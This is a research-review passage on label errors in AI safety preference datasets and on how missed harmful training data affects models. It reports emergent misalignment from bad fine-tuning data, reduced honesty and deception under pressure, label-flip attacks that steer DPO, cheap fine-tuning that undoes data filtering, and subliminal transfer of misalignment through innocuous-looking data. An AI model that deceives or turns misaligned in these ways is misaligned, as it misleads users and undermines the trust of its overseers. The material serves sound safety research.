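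It is also unclear how much the cleaning improved the trained models. In the main experiments, every model was trained on the cleaned pairs, so there is no direct comparison with the uncleaned ones. The nearest comparison uses 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, each combining a response that annotators labelled safe with one they labelled unsafe. After standard DPO on these pairs, one model, LLaMA-3-8B, gave harmful responses to 72% of test prompts, compared with 22% after training on PiKacHHU. The researchers suspect that BeaverTails still contains more label noise. But the datasets also differ in other ways, including that BeaverTails averages almost ten pairs per prompt, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to wrong labels.

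### Why HH-RLHF gives both 6.6% and 43.7%

Most of the difference between these two estimates comes from the choice of pairs. Chehbouni and colleagues read only the harmless part, where every user was trying to elicit harm. The other team used 49,388 single-turn pairs, and at least 4,500 of them must be from the helpful part, because the harmless part has only about 44,850 pairs. Some of those are conversations with several turns, so the real number from the helpful part is probably much higher. A question about a recipe will usually get two safe responses, which would also explain why 85% of the other team's pairs contained nothing unsafe.

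The harmless part makes up 26% of the full training set. If 43.7% of its chosen responses were harmful and none of the helpful part's were, the rate for the whole set would be about 11.6%. The harmless part may make up a smaller share of the single-turn pairs, which would bring the rate closer to 6.6%.

The standards also differed. Chehbouni and colleagues counted any explicit answer to a harmful request as harmful, and the requests included theft, invasion of privacy and unpleasant pranks. GPT-4o-mini's policy covered four areas, and a tip for a mild prank might not fall under any of them. Although the lists of harms overlap, a response can easily count as harmful under only one of them.

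Finally, GPT-4o-mini probably missed some harm. If 13% of its "safe" verdicts on the chosen responses were wrong, as in the check of 200, the harmful share would rise from 6.6% to about 19%. This is probably an overestimate, because the check used responses to harmful requests and most requests in HH-RLHF are ordinary. Still, the corrections are large enough that the two studies need not contradict each other.

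The right estimate depends on how the data will be used. A developer who wants examples of safe behaviour would turn to the harmless part, so the audit's 43.7% is the relevant estimate. The 6.6% is closer to what a developer would find in a mixture of helpful and harmless conversations, but it is little help in predicting how the model will respond to someone trying to get harmful content.

### Label errors found by algorithms

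Reading every response is slow, so some researchers use algorithms to look for labels that seem out of place. The method of Zhu and colleagues has four steps:

1. Convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and find its nearest neighbours, the texts with the most similar numbers. The method assumes that neighbours have the same true label.
2. Count how often neighbours' observed labels agree. If three neighbours have the labels "safe", "unsafe" and "unsafe", at least one label must be wrong under that assumption. The frequencies of such patterns give equations for how common each class is and how often its members get the wrong label.
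3. Use Bayes' rule to convert these rates into the share of wrong labels within each labelled class.
4. Rank the examples in each class by how well their labels match their neighbours', and flag that share from the bottom of the ranking.

If the method estimates that 5% of 10,000 "harmless" labels are wrong, for example, it flags the 500 that agree least with the labels of similar texts. A flag doesn't mean that anyone has found the text harmful.

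The algorithm flagged and changed an average of 6.16% of labels across 11 datasets, and people did not verify all of these changes. Seven of the 11 datasets are different labels on the same two million Jigsaw comments, so the average covers a narrower range of data than the count suggests. The share of changed labels ranges from 2.2% for obscene comments to 15.1% for the harmless part of HH-RLHF. Some of the flags are plainly right. For example, one BeaverTails reply that said there was no legal way to hack Amazon for free books had been labeled "unsafe".

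The true number of errors could also be higher than the number flagged. For BeaverTails, the algorithm estimates that 15.4% of safe conversations and 11.1% of unsafe ones have the wrong label. If so, at least 11.1% of all labels are wrong, whatever the mix of safe and unsafe conversations, but the algorithm changed only 6.96%. Zhu and colleagues describe their cleaning as conservative.

#### One dataset read in two ways

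Zhu and colleagues analysed the harmless part of HH-RLHF in two ways, and the comparison gives the clearest measurement of the errors caused by treating "chosen" as "harmless". They first split each pair, labelling the chosen conversation harmless and the rejected one harmful. The algorithm flagged 15.11% of these labels. When they kept the pairs whole and labelled only which conversation was more harmful, it flagged 5.4%.

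On the split data, the algorithm also estimated that harmful and harmless conversations were equally likely to be labelled "harmless", at 50.2%. By that estimate, the label is no better than chance at identifying harmless conversations. Zhu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the splitting, since both conversations in a pair can be harmful but only one is labelled harmful.

The estimate is probably somewhat too pessimistic. The two conversations in a pair often differ only in the last response, so each is likely to be among the other's nearest neighbours, and after the split they always have opposite labels. The algorithm will therefore detect a conflict between neighbours even when both labels are correct.

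But training results support the main point. Classifiers based on BERT and GPT-2 that were trained on the split labels reached 48.0% and 52.2% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Llama 2, trained on whole pairs, identified the more harmful conversation in 70.2% of cases. Part of the gap may be due to Llama 2 being a much more capable model, but the comparisons clearly contain information that the smaller classifiers could not get from the split labels.

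After cleaning, accuracy on the split data rose to 63.2% for BERT and 61.5% for GPT-2. Zhu and colleagues measured this on test examples whose original and cleaned labels agreed. This is fairer than their other test, which scored each model on labels from its own source, so cleaning changed the test answers as well as the training data. Cleaning helped most on the split data, where a rule had created the errors. In the fairer test, accuracy on the three remaining conversation datasets rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

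The researchers also tested the algorithm against human judgement for toxicity in the Jigsaw comments. They took 1,000 flagged comments and 1,000 others, and people relabelled those on which the algorithm and the original label disagreed. On this sample, cleaning raised BERT's F1 score from 47.3 to 53.9 and GPT-2's from 41.3 to 55.2, so at least some of the algorithm's changes were improvements by human standards.

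#### Cleanlab's estimate of 38.97%

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher estimate for HH-RLHF. The estimate comes from Cleanlab, a software library that implements Northcutt and colleagues' confident-learning method and flags labels that a classifier confidently contradicts. Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of the 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF (38.97%), but only 1.44% of those in PKU-SafeRLHF.

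The researchers probably split the pairs and tested each response separately, since 321,600 samples is exactly twice HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, and this may explain the result. A classifier given a single response has no information about the one the annotator compared it with. The same mediocre answer could correctly be labeled "chosen" when paired with a terrible answer and "rejected" when paired with a good one. If single responses gave no clue to their labels, the classifier would be wrong about half the time, and a method that relies on its predictions could flag close to half the data even if every label were correct.

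The other datasets in the same comparison fit this explanation. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, which rate each response separately, have estimated error rates of 3.6% and 6.1%. SHP, which consists of comparisons between forum comments, has a rate of 47.8%. Pan, Yang and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF's severity ratings as labels in their experiments, and the 1.44% probably refers to these too. If so, it doesn't conflict with the finding that 82.2% of chosen responses are unsafe, because the severity labels could be almost perfectly consistent while most of the chosen responses had a severity above zero.

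A low share of flags also does not prove that the labels are good. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset of 400,000 document images, explains that Cleanlab and two similar methods assume errors are rare, because each method checks the labels with a model trained on those same labels. The errors in RVL-CDIP were frequent and followed a pattern that the model learned. It gave the wrong labels high confidence, so the auditors had to rely on human review. Cleanlab could likewise miss a certain kind of harmful response if annotators consistently marked it as safe.

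The table sets the estimates side by side. None of the last four is a count of confirmed mistakes.

| Study | Data | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chehbouni and colleagues | HH-RLHF, harmless part | Chosen responses that researchers judged harmful | 43.7% |
| Kumar, Smith and Yadav | HH-RLHF, single-turn | Chosen responses that GPT-4o-mini judged unsafe | 6.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues | HH-RLHF, harmless part, pairs split | Labels that conflict with those of similar texts | 15.11% |
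| Zhu and colleagues | HH-RLHF, harmless part, pairs whole | Comparisons that conflict with those of similar pairs | 5.4% |
| Pan, Yang and colleagues | HH-RLHF, probably split | Labels that a classifier contradicts | 38.97% |

### Mistakes and disagreements

Some labels are mistakes that the annotator would correct on a second look. Others reflect a difference of opinion about what is harmful. An algorithm that looks for unusual labels will flag both, and changing the second kind just replaces one person's view with another's.

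One example from HH-RLHF looks like a mistake. A user asks for a US senator's home address, and the dataset marks a refusal as worse than the chosen response, "Sure, what's your question?" Kumar, Smith and Yadav explain the label by saying that annotators were judging helpfulness. But Chehbouni and colleagues list the same question among the provocative prompts from the harmless part of the dataset, where annotators were asked only about harm. Refusing to give out someone's address does not seem like the more harmful response.

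Disagreement is more common than such clear cases. To check their audit, Chehbouni and colleagues had 400 conversations annotated again and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. Given how common each category was, this means that the two sets of labels differed on about 120 conversations, or 30%.

However, the totals barely changed, with 162 harmful conversations in one set and 170 in the other. (The second set's published totals add up to 413, so at least one of them is slightly off.) The differences must have largely cancelled out, which makes the overall rate of 43.7% more reliable than the label on any particular conversation. A team with a stricter or looser idea of harm could still get a different rate.

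One disputed conversation was about the Black Lives Matter movement. The model wrote that it wouldn't call itself a supporter because it would prefer the movement to be less confrontational. One annotator considered this harmful and the other considered it acceptable. Neither had overlooked anything in the text, so rereading it would probably not have resolved the disagreement.

A written rule can reduce such disputes, but two datasets may follow different rules. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a method for judging safety against a written policy, re-examined labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. Most of the changed labels were on responses that stated potentially dangerous facts neutrally. PKU-SafeRLHF's rule allows a response to a harmful prompt if the response avoids enabling harm, while *CourtGuard* applied a stricter test of enabling harm. Both labels could be right under their own rules, and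 the paper concludes that the changes were "not random noise".

Annotators can also disagree about comparisons because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, ranking two harmful conversations, or two safe ones, can be subjective. In the invented example, one annotator might consider loud music worse than flat tyres because it would disturb the whole building. "Chosen" and "rejected" would then swap places, even though both annotators thought both responses were harmful. Asking them separately whether each response was acceptable would have shown that they agreed.

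Mistakes are particularly hard to separate from disagreements automatically. Chong, Hong and Manning, in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022), used real disagreements between annotators to create test data with realistic errors. Randomly assigned wrong labels were easy to detect because they were much harder to fit a model to than correct ones. Wrong labels from human annotators overlapped far more with correct labels in how hard they were to fit, since people tend to make mistakes on texts that are hard to judge. The labels most in need of review are therefore among the hardest to find automatically.

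More annotators can help with the senator's address because most people would spot the mistake. For the reply about Black Lives Matter, they would give a better estimate of how opinion is divided, but the developer would still have to decide whether to let the model say it.

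## How missed and mislabelled examples change a trained model

Random labelling errors do little damage to a trained model. Errors that consistently mark harmful examples as safe should do more, and imputed labels mostly produce errors of this kind. Experiments that vary the share of bad training examples have not produced a consistent safe level. Some language models gave no harmful answers on standard tests until a quarter or more of their fine-tuning data was bad. Others misbehaved at 5%, but only when a question resembled the bad examples.

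### From a wrong label to behaviour

Suppose a filter passes a response that explains how to open a neighbour's front door without a key, and developers fine-tune a model on that response. Each training step makes every word of the response a little more probable after the words before it.

In a preference pair, a wrong label means that "chosen" and "rejected" have swapped places. Reward models and DPO both calculate a probability p that the chosen response beats the other, and the pair then pulls on the model with a force proportional to 1 − p. When a model already gives the better response an 88% chance, a correctly labelled pair pulls with a weight of 0.12. The same pair with its labels swapped pulls the other way with a weight of 0.88. Wrong pairs therefore pull harder as the model improves, until the two sides balance. If a share ε of otherwise identical pairs has swapped labels, that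 happens when

(1 − ε)(1 − p) = εp

which gives p = 1 − ε. With a quarter of the labels swapped, the model settles at 75%, where clean labels would have taken it close to 100%. It still ranks the better response first, but by a smaller margin.

A reward model's errors also affect the language model trained on its scores. If the reward model overrates some kind of harmful response, the language model is rewarded every time it writes one.

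Wrong labels can give a guard model a blind spot, such as the one for politely worded harmful requests described earlier. If developers filter their next dataset with that model, the miss rate for these requests could rise from the original filter's 70% to nearly 100%. This is a calculated worst case. A guard model that outputs probabilities might give these requests about a 0.3 probability of being harmful, well above ordinary text, so a developer with a low cut-off would still catch them. The model may also catch some polite requests by applying what it learned from blunt ones.

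### Random errors in preference data

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted preference labels to test how much label noise a reward model could tolerate. They used HelpSteer2, in which annotators rated each pair of responses on a seven-level scale from −3 (the first is much worse) to +3 (the first is much better). They replaced some of the labels with random draws from the same seven levels and trained a reward model on the corrupted data. They then used two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, to measure how often the model gave the better of two responses the higher score. Guessing would score about 0.5.

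Three of the seven levels lie on the opposite side from any given preference, so a random draw has a three-in-seven chance of reversing it. The second column of the table follows from this rate.

| Labels redrawn | Preferences reversed | RewardBench average | RewardBench safety | RM-Bench safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.897 | 0.873 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.878 | 0.826 |
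| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.743 | 0.815 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.398 |

Safety scores fell less than the average score. Even with half the labels redrawn, the model ranked 88% of RewardBench's safety pairs correctly. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences give a clearer signal, which a model can still learn from noisier labels.

The 25% row is milder than it sounds, since only about one preference in nine is reversed. Part of the fall from 0.843 to 0.804 may also be due to chance. In another set of runs, the researchers moved labels up or down by one level, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. The RewardBench average in those runs ranged from 0.808 to 0.846 with no clear trend, and it was highest when they moved every label.

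Random swaps do so little because they mostly cancel out. If a fraction ε of the pairs is swapped, 1 − 2ε of the signal survives, which is 78% when ε is 0.11. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that corrects for this loss by subtracting the expected contribution of the swapped pairs and dividing the remainder by 1 − 2ε, which restores the signal to its original size. The guide puts ε between 0.05 and 0.2 for most human annotation, so 60% to 90% of the signal would survive without the correction. At ε = 0.5 the labels carry no information, so no correction can help.

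This correction assumes that every pair is equally likely to have a swapped label. A bias towards one position, such as picking whichever response comes first, doesn't seem to be a serious problem. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, this asymmetric noise is equivalent to symmetric noise. The proof appears to concern only the order of the two responses, so it wouldn't help with errors that depend on what a response contains.

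### Errors that all run one way

A classifier's decision boundary lies where a text is equally likely to be labelled "harmful" or "harmless". Randomly flipping labels makes them less informative but leaves the boundary at η = 0.5, where η is the true probability that a text of a given kind is harmful.

Suppose a filter misses 20% of harmful texts of every kind and never flags a harmless one. A text with probability η of being harmful is then labelled "harmful" with probability 0.8η, which reaches one half only at η = 0.625. A classifier that learns these labels and picks the more likely one will treat texts with a 50% to 62.5% chance of being harmful as harmless. With a miss rate of 40%, the threshold rises to about 83%.

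The rule "passed the filter, so harmless" can err only by marking harmful examples as safe. If developers discard the flagged text, as they usually do before pretraining or fine-tuning, every labelling error left in the dataset is of this kind. Treating "chosen" as "harmless" has the same bias. A guard model's training set keeps the flagged text, so it also contains false alarms, but the two kinds of error rarely balance. On ToxicChat, Perspective produced far more misses than false alarms. Labels from an instruction are the main exception, since they can be wrong in either direction.

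Afsharrad and colleagues didn't test one-sided errors, so their results can't show how well a reward model tolerates them. They also didn't concentrate the errors in one kind of text, as a filter does. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) deals with the extreme case, an attacker who chooses which labels to swap to steer the model towards a particular behaviour. The attacker doesn't need to add many new pairs. The paper's defence reduces the influence of pairs whose swap would change training the most, which makes sense only if some swaps matter far more than others. A filter's mistakes aren't deliberate, but if they are concentrated in one subject, they resemble such an attack more than random noise.

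### How much harmful data is enough

Some researchers have measured the effect of missed examples by fine-tuning copies of a model on datasets with different shares of bad examples. Most look for emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behaviour beyond the subject of the bad examples.

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad data. The model began to give misaligned answers when 25% of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, or when 75% were insecure code. The researchers also tracked a pattern of activity inside the model that is typical of toxic speech by disreputable characters. This pattern became clearly stronger when only 5% of the data was bad, while the model's misalignment score was still zero.

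The misalignment seemed easy to reverse. Training the model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, give reason to doubt both the clean scores and the easy repair. They fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then asked them general questions, such as what they would wish for. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts look a little like the insecure code examples. With 20% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to these prompts 22.3% of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Some misalignment appeared with as little as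 5% insecure code.

Training on good data afterwards had the same weakness. After 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, models that had learned from insecure code could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt hinted at code. The researchers also retested flawed code that users had requested for teaching, which had seemed not to cause emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1 became misaligned after training on it, but showed this only when test prompts resembled the training prompts.

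Another of their experiments used data closer to what would remain if a filter missed one kind of harmful example. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3% of its answers were misaligned, and when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% were.

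Only a fifth of those recipes were bad, but they included every fish recipe. A filter that misses harmful examples on one subject can produce the same pattern at a much lower overall rate. If a dataset of 10,000 examples has 200 harmful ones about a single subject and the filter misses them all, only about 2% of the filtered data is harmful, but every example on that subject may be. The recipe results suggest that a model could learn to misbehave only on that subject, although none of these experiments tested a share as low as 2%.

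Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested lower shares of bad data. They added wrong medical advice to a standard instruction dataset and measured whether models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. With 1% bad data, the honesty score fell by 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and by 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the original models. Their second test, of deceptive behaviour, is less convincing. Qwen's deception rate rose from 18.9% after training on clean data to 22.8% with 2% bad data and 26.3% with 20%. Llama's rate fluctuated, at 25.7% with clean data, 21.1% with 5% bad data, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. The published percentages fit a test of about 180 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

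A small test can also hide harm. In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) mixed harmful medical advice into the training data of a model with half a billion parameters. Harmful answers first appeared at 7.5% contamination, but the model's internal activity had already shifted measurably at 1%. Parekh tested the model's answers with only 30 prompts. A model that gave harmful answers 5% of the time would give none in about one of five such tests. The result therefore agrees with the finding about GPT-4o's internal activity but adds little evidence for it.

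Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on data with 10% to 90% wrong answers about code, finance, health and law. They contradict themselves about the lower shares, calling the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data insignificant in one passage and reporting a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers in another. According to their graph captions, misalignment became noticeable only above 75% wrong data, and not at all for code.

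| Study | Bad data | Share | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | Wrong health advice | 25% | Misaligned answers to standard questions |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | Insecure code | 75% | Misaligned answers to standard questions |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | Either | 5% | A change in internal activity only |
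| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | 5% | Misaligned answers to prompts that resemble code |
| Hu and colleagues | Wrong medical advice | 1% | Less honesty under pressure |
| Parekh | Harmful medical advice | 7.5% | Harmful answers on a 30-prompt test |

The lowest share of bad examples that causes trouble evidently depends on the test as much as on the data. A developer who checks only whether a model refuses harmful requests could miss the problem at any share. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which alternates good and bad training data, reports that emergent misalignment mainly changes a model's answers to harmless questions and leaves its answers to harmful ones largely unchanged.

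### Whether a few examples carry most of the effect

If a handful of examples caused most of the harm, a filter could miss many others with little effect. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues tested this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (September 2026), using datasets of bad advice about cars, careers and education. They estimated each example's influence by comparing the change it would make to the model with the change that would make misaligned answers more likely. To check the estimates, they removed or kept examples according to their estimated influence and retrained the model 12 times for each condition.

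After training on all 5,900 examples of bad career advice, the language model OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The researchers also divided the examples into ten groups by influence and trained a model on each. Misalignment fell fairly steadily from the most influential group to the least, so the effect didn't come from a few exceptional examples.

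A random 5% of the bad advice, about 295 examples, caused as much misalignment as the full set. A filter that caught a random 95% of it would therefore not have reduced the misalignment if the model had been trained only on the remaining 5%. In practice, the missed examples would be mixed with thousands of good ones, and the experiment doesn't show how many good examples it takes to prevent the effect.

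Harmfulness scores did not reliably identify the examples that most influenced misalignment. The guard model WildGuard classified all the bad advice as harmful, but removing the examples it scored as most harmful barely changed the misalignment rate. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998, against 0.917 for influence scores), yet filtering by influence reduced misalignment at least as much as filtering by WildGuard's scores.

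A training example's influence also varies between models. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, while scores from different models were sometimes negatively correlated. The example that harms one model most may therefore do relatively little harm to another.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to the fine-tuning dataset Tulu 3. They removed the 20% of examples whose effect on a model most resembled that of unsafe responses. This cut the success rate of GCG, an automated jailbreaking method, by up to 22%, a better result than filtering with a language model as judge. It also meant discarding almost 190,000 examples. As a share of the data, that is several times the 3% or so of a similar Tulu mixture that Llama Guard 2 had not classified as safe.

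### *No Safe Dose*

In the most detailed experiment on filtered data, *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on seven datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They started with 7.94 million images, all made by other image generators. LlavaGuard, a guard model for images, flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) for content such as nudity, violence and weapons. The researchers removed these images for one dataset, and for others duplicated them or took smaller samples.

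Each finished model produced 10,000 images, 1,000 from ordinary prompts and 9,000 from prompts likely to elicit unsafe images. LlavaGuard judged the images. The last column of the table shows the rate after further training on safe images.

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe outputs | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 26.6% |
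| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 29.3% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 30.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 33.1% |

More unsafe training images led to more unsafe outputs, and the share mattered more than the number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe when the training set had 7.94 million images and 26.2% when it had one million. Diluting the unsafe images therefore helped, at least with a fixed amount of training. Doubling the usual 100,000 training steps made little difference, although the model processed each unsafe image twice as often. With 0.6% unsafe images, the rate of unsafe outputs was 18.4% after the usual training and 18.8% after the longer training.

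The first unsafe images did the most damage. Going from 0% to 1.2% added 4.1 percentage points, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. The researchers fitted a curve to the seven results:

unsafe outputs = 16.6 + 10.6 × pⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + pⁿ)

where p is the unsafe share in percent and n is 1.16. The curve reaches half of its maximum rise at 1.2%. Applied to a filter with 60% recall and no false alarms, it predicts a fall from 21.9% to 19.4% if 1.2% of the images were unsafe to begin with, but only from 26.3% to 25.1% if 9.6% were. So a mediocre filter would help more on data that was fairly clean already. A curve with four adjustable numbers will fit seven points rather easily, though, so these predictions are rough.

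Ordinary prompts led to unsafe images about 1% of the time, regardless of the training data. A developer who tested only with such prompts would have found no difference between models trained on the filtered and unfiltered datasets.

#### Why the filtered model still produced unsafe images

The model trained only on images that had passed LlavaGuard still produced 16.6% unsafe images. LlavaGuard may have missed some unsafe training images, so Friedrich and colleagues had three other classifiers judge the filtered pool. Only 1.0% of the images were flagged by two or more of them. The researchers then discarded the 14.7% of images that at least one classifier had flagged and trained a new model from scratch, which produced 13.6% unsafe images. A model trained on a smaller pool of 769,000 images that had passed all four classifiers produced 13.8% unsafe images, compared with 15.3% for a model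 trained on an equally large pool that had passed only LlavaGuard.

These results are fairly consistent. If 1.2% unsafe images add about four points, another 1% that LlavaGuard missed would add roughly three, about what the stricter filter removed. Missed images would then explain only a small part of the 16.6%. Even the three points are uncertain, because the 0% model's average rate varied from 14.5% to 19.3% across five retraining runs from random starting points. The benefit of the original filter is better established, since the averages over all these runs were 17.7% with filtering and 21.8% without.

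Much of the remainder probably comes from the model's ability to combine concepts. If it has learned to draw people, knives and red paint from harmless pictures, it can presumably put them together when a prompt calls for it. The component that interprets prompts also contributes. It was trained on data that hadn't gone through this filter, and replacing it with SafeCLIP, a version designed to ignore unsafe concepts, lowered the rate of unsafe images to 9.6%. Training on photographs didn't help, since a model trained on 1.49 million real web images that LlavaGuard had passed produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time.

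It's also possible that all four judges miss the same kinds of image, in which case the strictest pool still contained unsafe content. The rates of unsafe outputs depend on which classifier judges them, ranging from 9.2% to 19.3% for the 0% model. Under all four classifiers, though, more unsafe training data led to more unsafe outputs.

The effect of an unsafe image varied with its subject. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images, but unsafe outputs involving weapons rose by 0.8 points between the 0% and 9.6% datasets. Nudity made up 27.9% of the unsafe training images, and unsafe outputs involving nudity rose by 2.4 points. A residual rate that counts every missed image equally would not show this difference.

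#### Fine-tuning on safe images

Developers usually train an image model further on a small set of attractive pictures. Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 3,100 images, all of which the four judges considered safe, and every model became less safe. The 0% model's rate of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, almost the same as the rate for a model trained on 5% unsafe images without this extra step.

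Fine-tuning reduced the benefit of filtering but did not remove it. The gap between the 0% and 9.6% models fell from 9.8 points to 6.9. According to the researchers, the extra training made the models better at drawing realistic pictures of any kind, including unsafe ones. If that explanation is right, none of the 3,100 pictures was mislabelled, and checking them more carefully would not have changed the result.

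### What imperfect filtering achieves

Removing the flagged images lowered the rate of unsafe outputs on the difficult prompts from 22.8% to 18.3%, a reduction of about a fifth, with no measurable loss of image quality. Friedrich and colleagues report a reduction of about 35%, but they compare the filtered dataset with the version in which they had raised the share of unsafe images to 5%. The smaller figure better indicates what a developer would gain by filtering this collection.

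Text models can gain more when developers combine filtering with other measures. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues reported that attacks on their model succeeded about 8% of the time, compared with about 39% for a model trained on ordinary web text. The filter was one of several safeguards, so it accounts for only part of the difference.

A filter that targets one subject aims instead to keep a model from learning dangerous facts at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats before pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models still lacked this knowledge after attackers fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of such text. Filtering caused no detectable loss of other abilities. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

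The protection from filtering may not last once other people can retrain the model. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a protein model whose developers had filtered its training data. The filtering worked, but about $80 of computing undid it. The result from *Deep Ignorance* is closer to this than it looks, because fine-tuning a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes roughly nine hours on one high-end graphics processor, which costs tens of dollars to rent. An attacker would also need to find the missing text, which for some subjects may be harder than paying for the computing.

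## Whether data that looks safe can teach harmful behaviour

Training data can make a model behave worse even when every example looks harmless. In most experiments that show this, a model that already had the unwanted trait wrote or scored the data used to train another model, and both models had started as copies of the same model. Nobody has measured how often this happens in ordinary training.

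### Numbers from a model that loves owls

To demonstrate subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues gave a language model an instruction saying that it loved owls, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining answers. They did not give the student the instruction about owls.

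The student still came to prefer owls. In tests with several animals and trees, students named their teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students whose teacher had no favourite gave the same answers 12% of the time. They had also trained on number lists, so training on numbers doesn't by itself explain the preference.

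Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. Fine-tuning on insecure code had made this teacher broadly misaligned, and the filter also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The students still gave harmful answers. In a more realistic version, the teacher solved maths problems and wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked aligned. Students trained on the misaligned teacher's solutions became misaligned, while students trained on aligned teachers' solutions did not.

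Cloud and colleagues looked for hints that the filters might have missed by asking language models to detect the traits in the data, showing models the data as examples in a prompt, and reading many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the traits. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that shuffling the numbers within each answer also destroyed the effect. If a cat-loving teacher had passed on its preference by writing more nines, because cats are said to have nine lives, shuffling would not have removed the extra nines.

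Changing the student's base model usually stopped the transfer too. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, since each could pass traits to the other. Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

### Why the starting weights matter

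A model's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The theorem of Cloud and colleagues concerns a teacher and a student that start with identical weights. For a student that learns by reducing the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, the argument has five steps:

1. The teacher takes one small training step, which changes its weights by d. This step lowers the teacher's loss, a number that measures how far the model is from its training goal.
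2. On any given input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jd. Here J lists how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. Both models have the same J because they started with the same weights.
3. The student takes a small step to reduce the difference. Its weights change by s = αJᵀJd, where α is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.
4. The product d·s shows whether the two steps point in similar directions. It equals α|Jd|², which can't be negative because it is a positive number times a square.
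5. Moving in a direction similar to d lowers the teacher's loss. So the student either gets slightly closer to the teacher's goal or, if Jd is zero, stays where it was.

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and its output for a certain input is 2a + b. The teacher's training raises a by 0.10 and lowers b by 0.05, so the output rises by 0.15. The student learns only that its output should be 0.15 higher. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so the student might raise a by 0.06 and b by 0.03. The student's b moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the shared increase in a outweighs this, so the dot product of their weight changes, d·s, is positive (0.0045). An input whose output depended on a and b in a different ratio would give the student more information about how the teacher's weights changed.

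The argument holds even if the input is unrelated to the teacher's goal, so number lists can in principle work as well as openly harmful text. But if the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, it has a different J, and the product in step 4 can be negative. Much of the difference between the two models' outputs would also be unrelated to the teacher's training.

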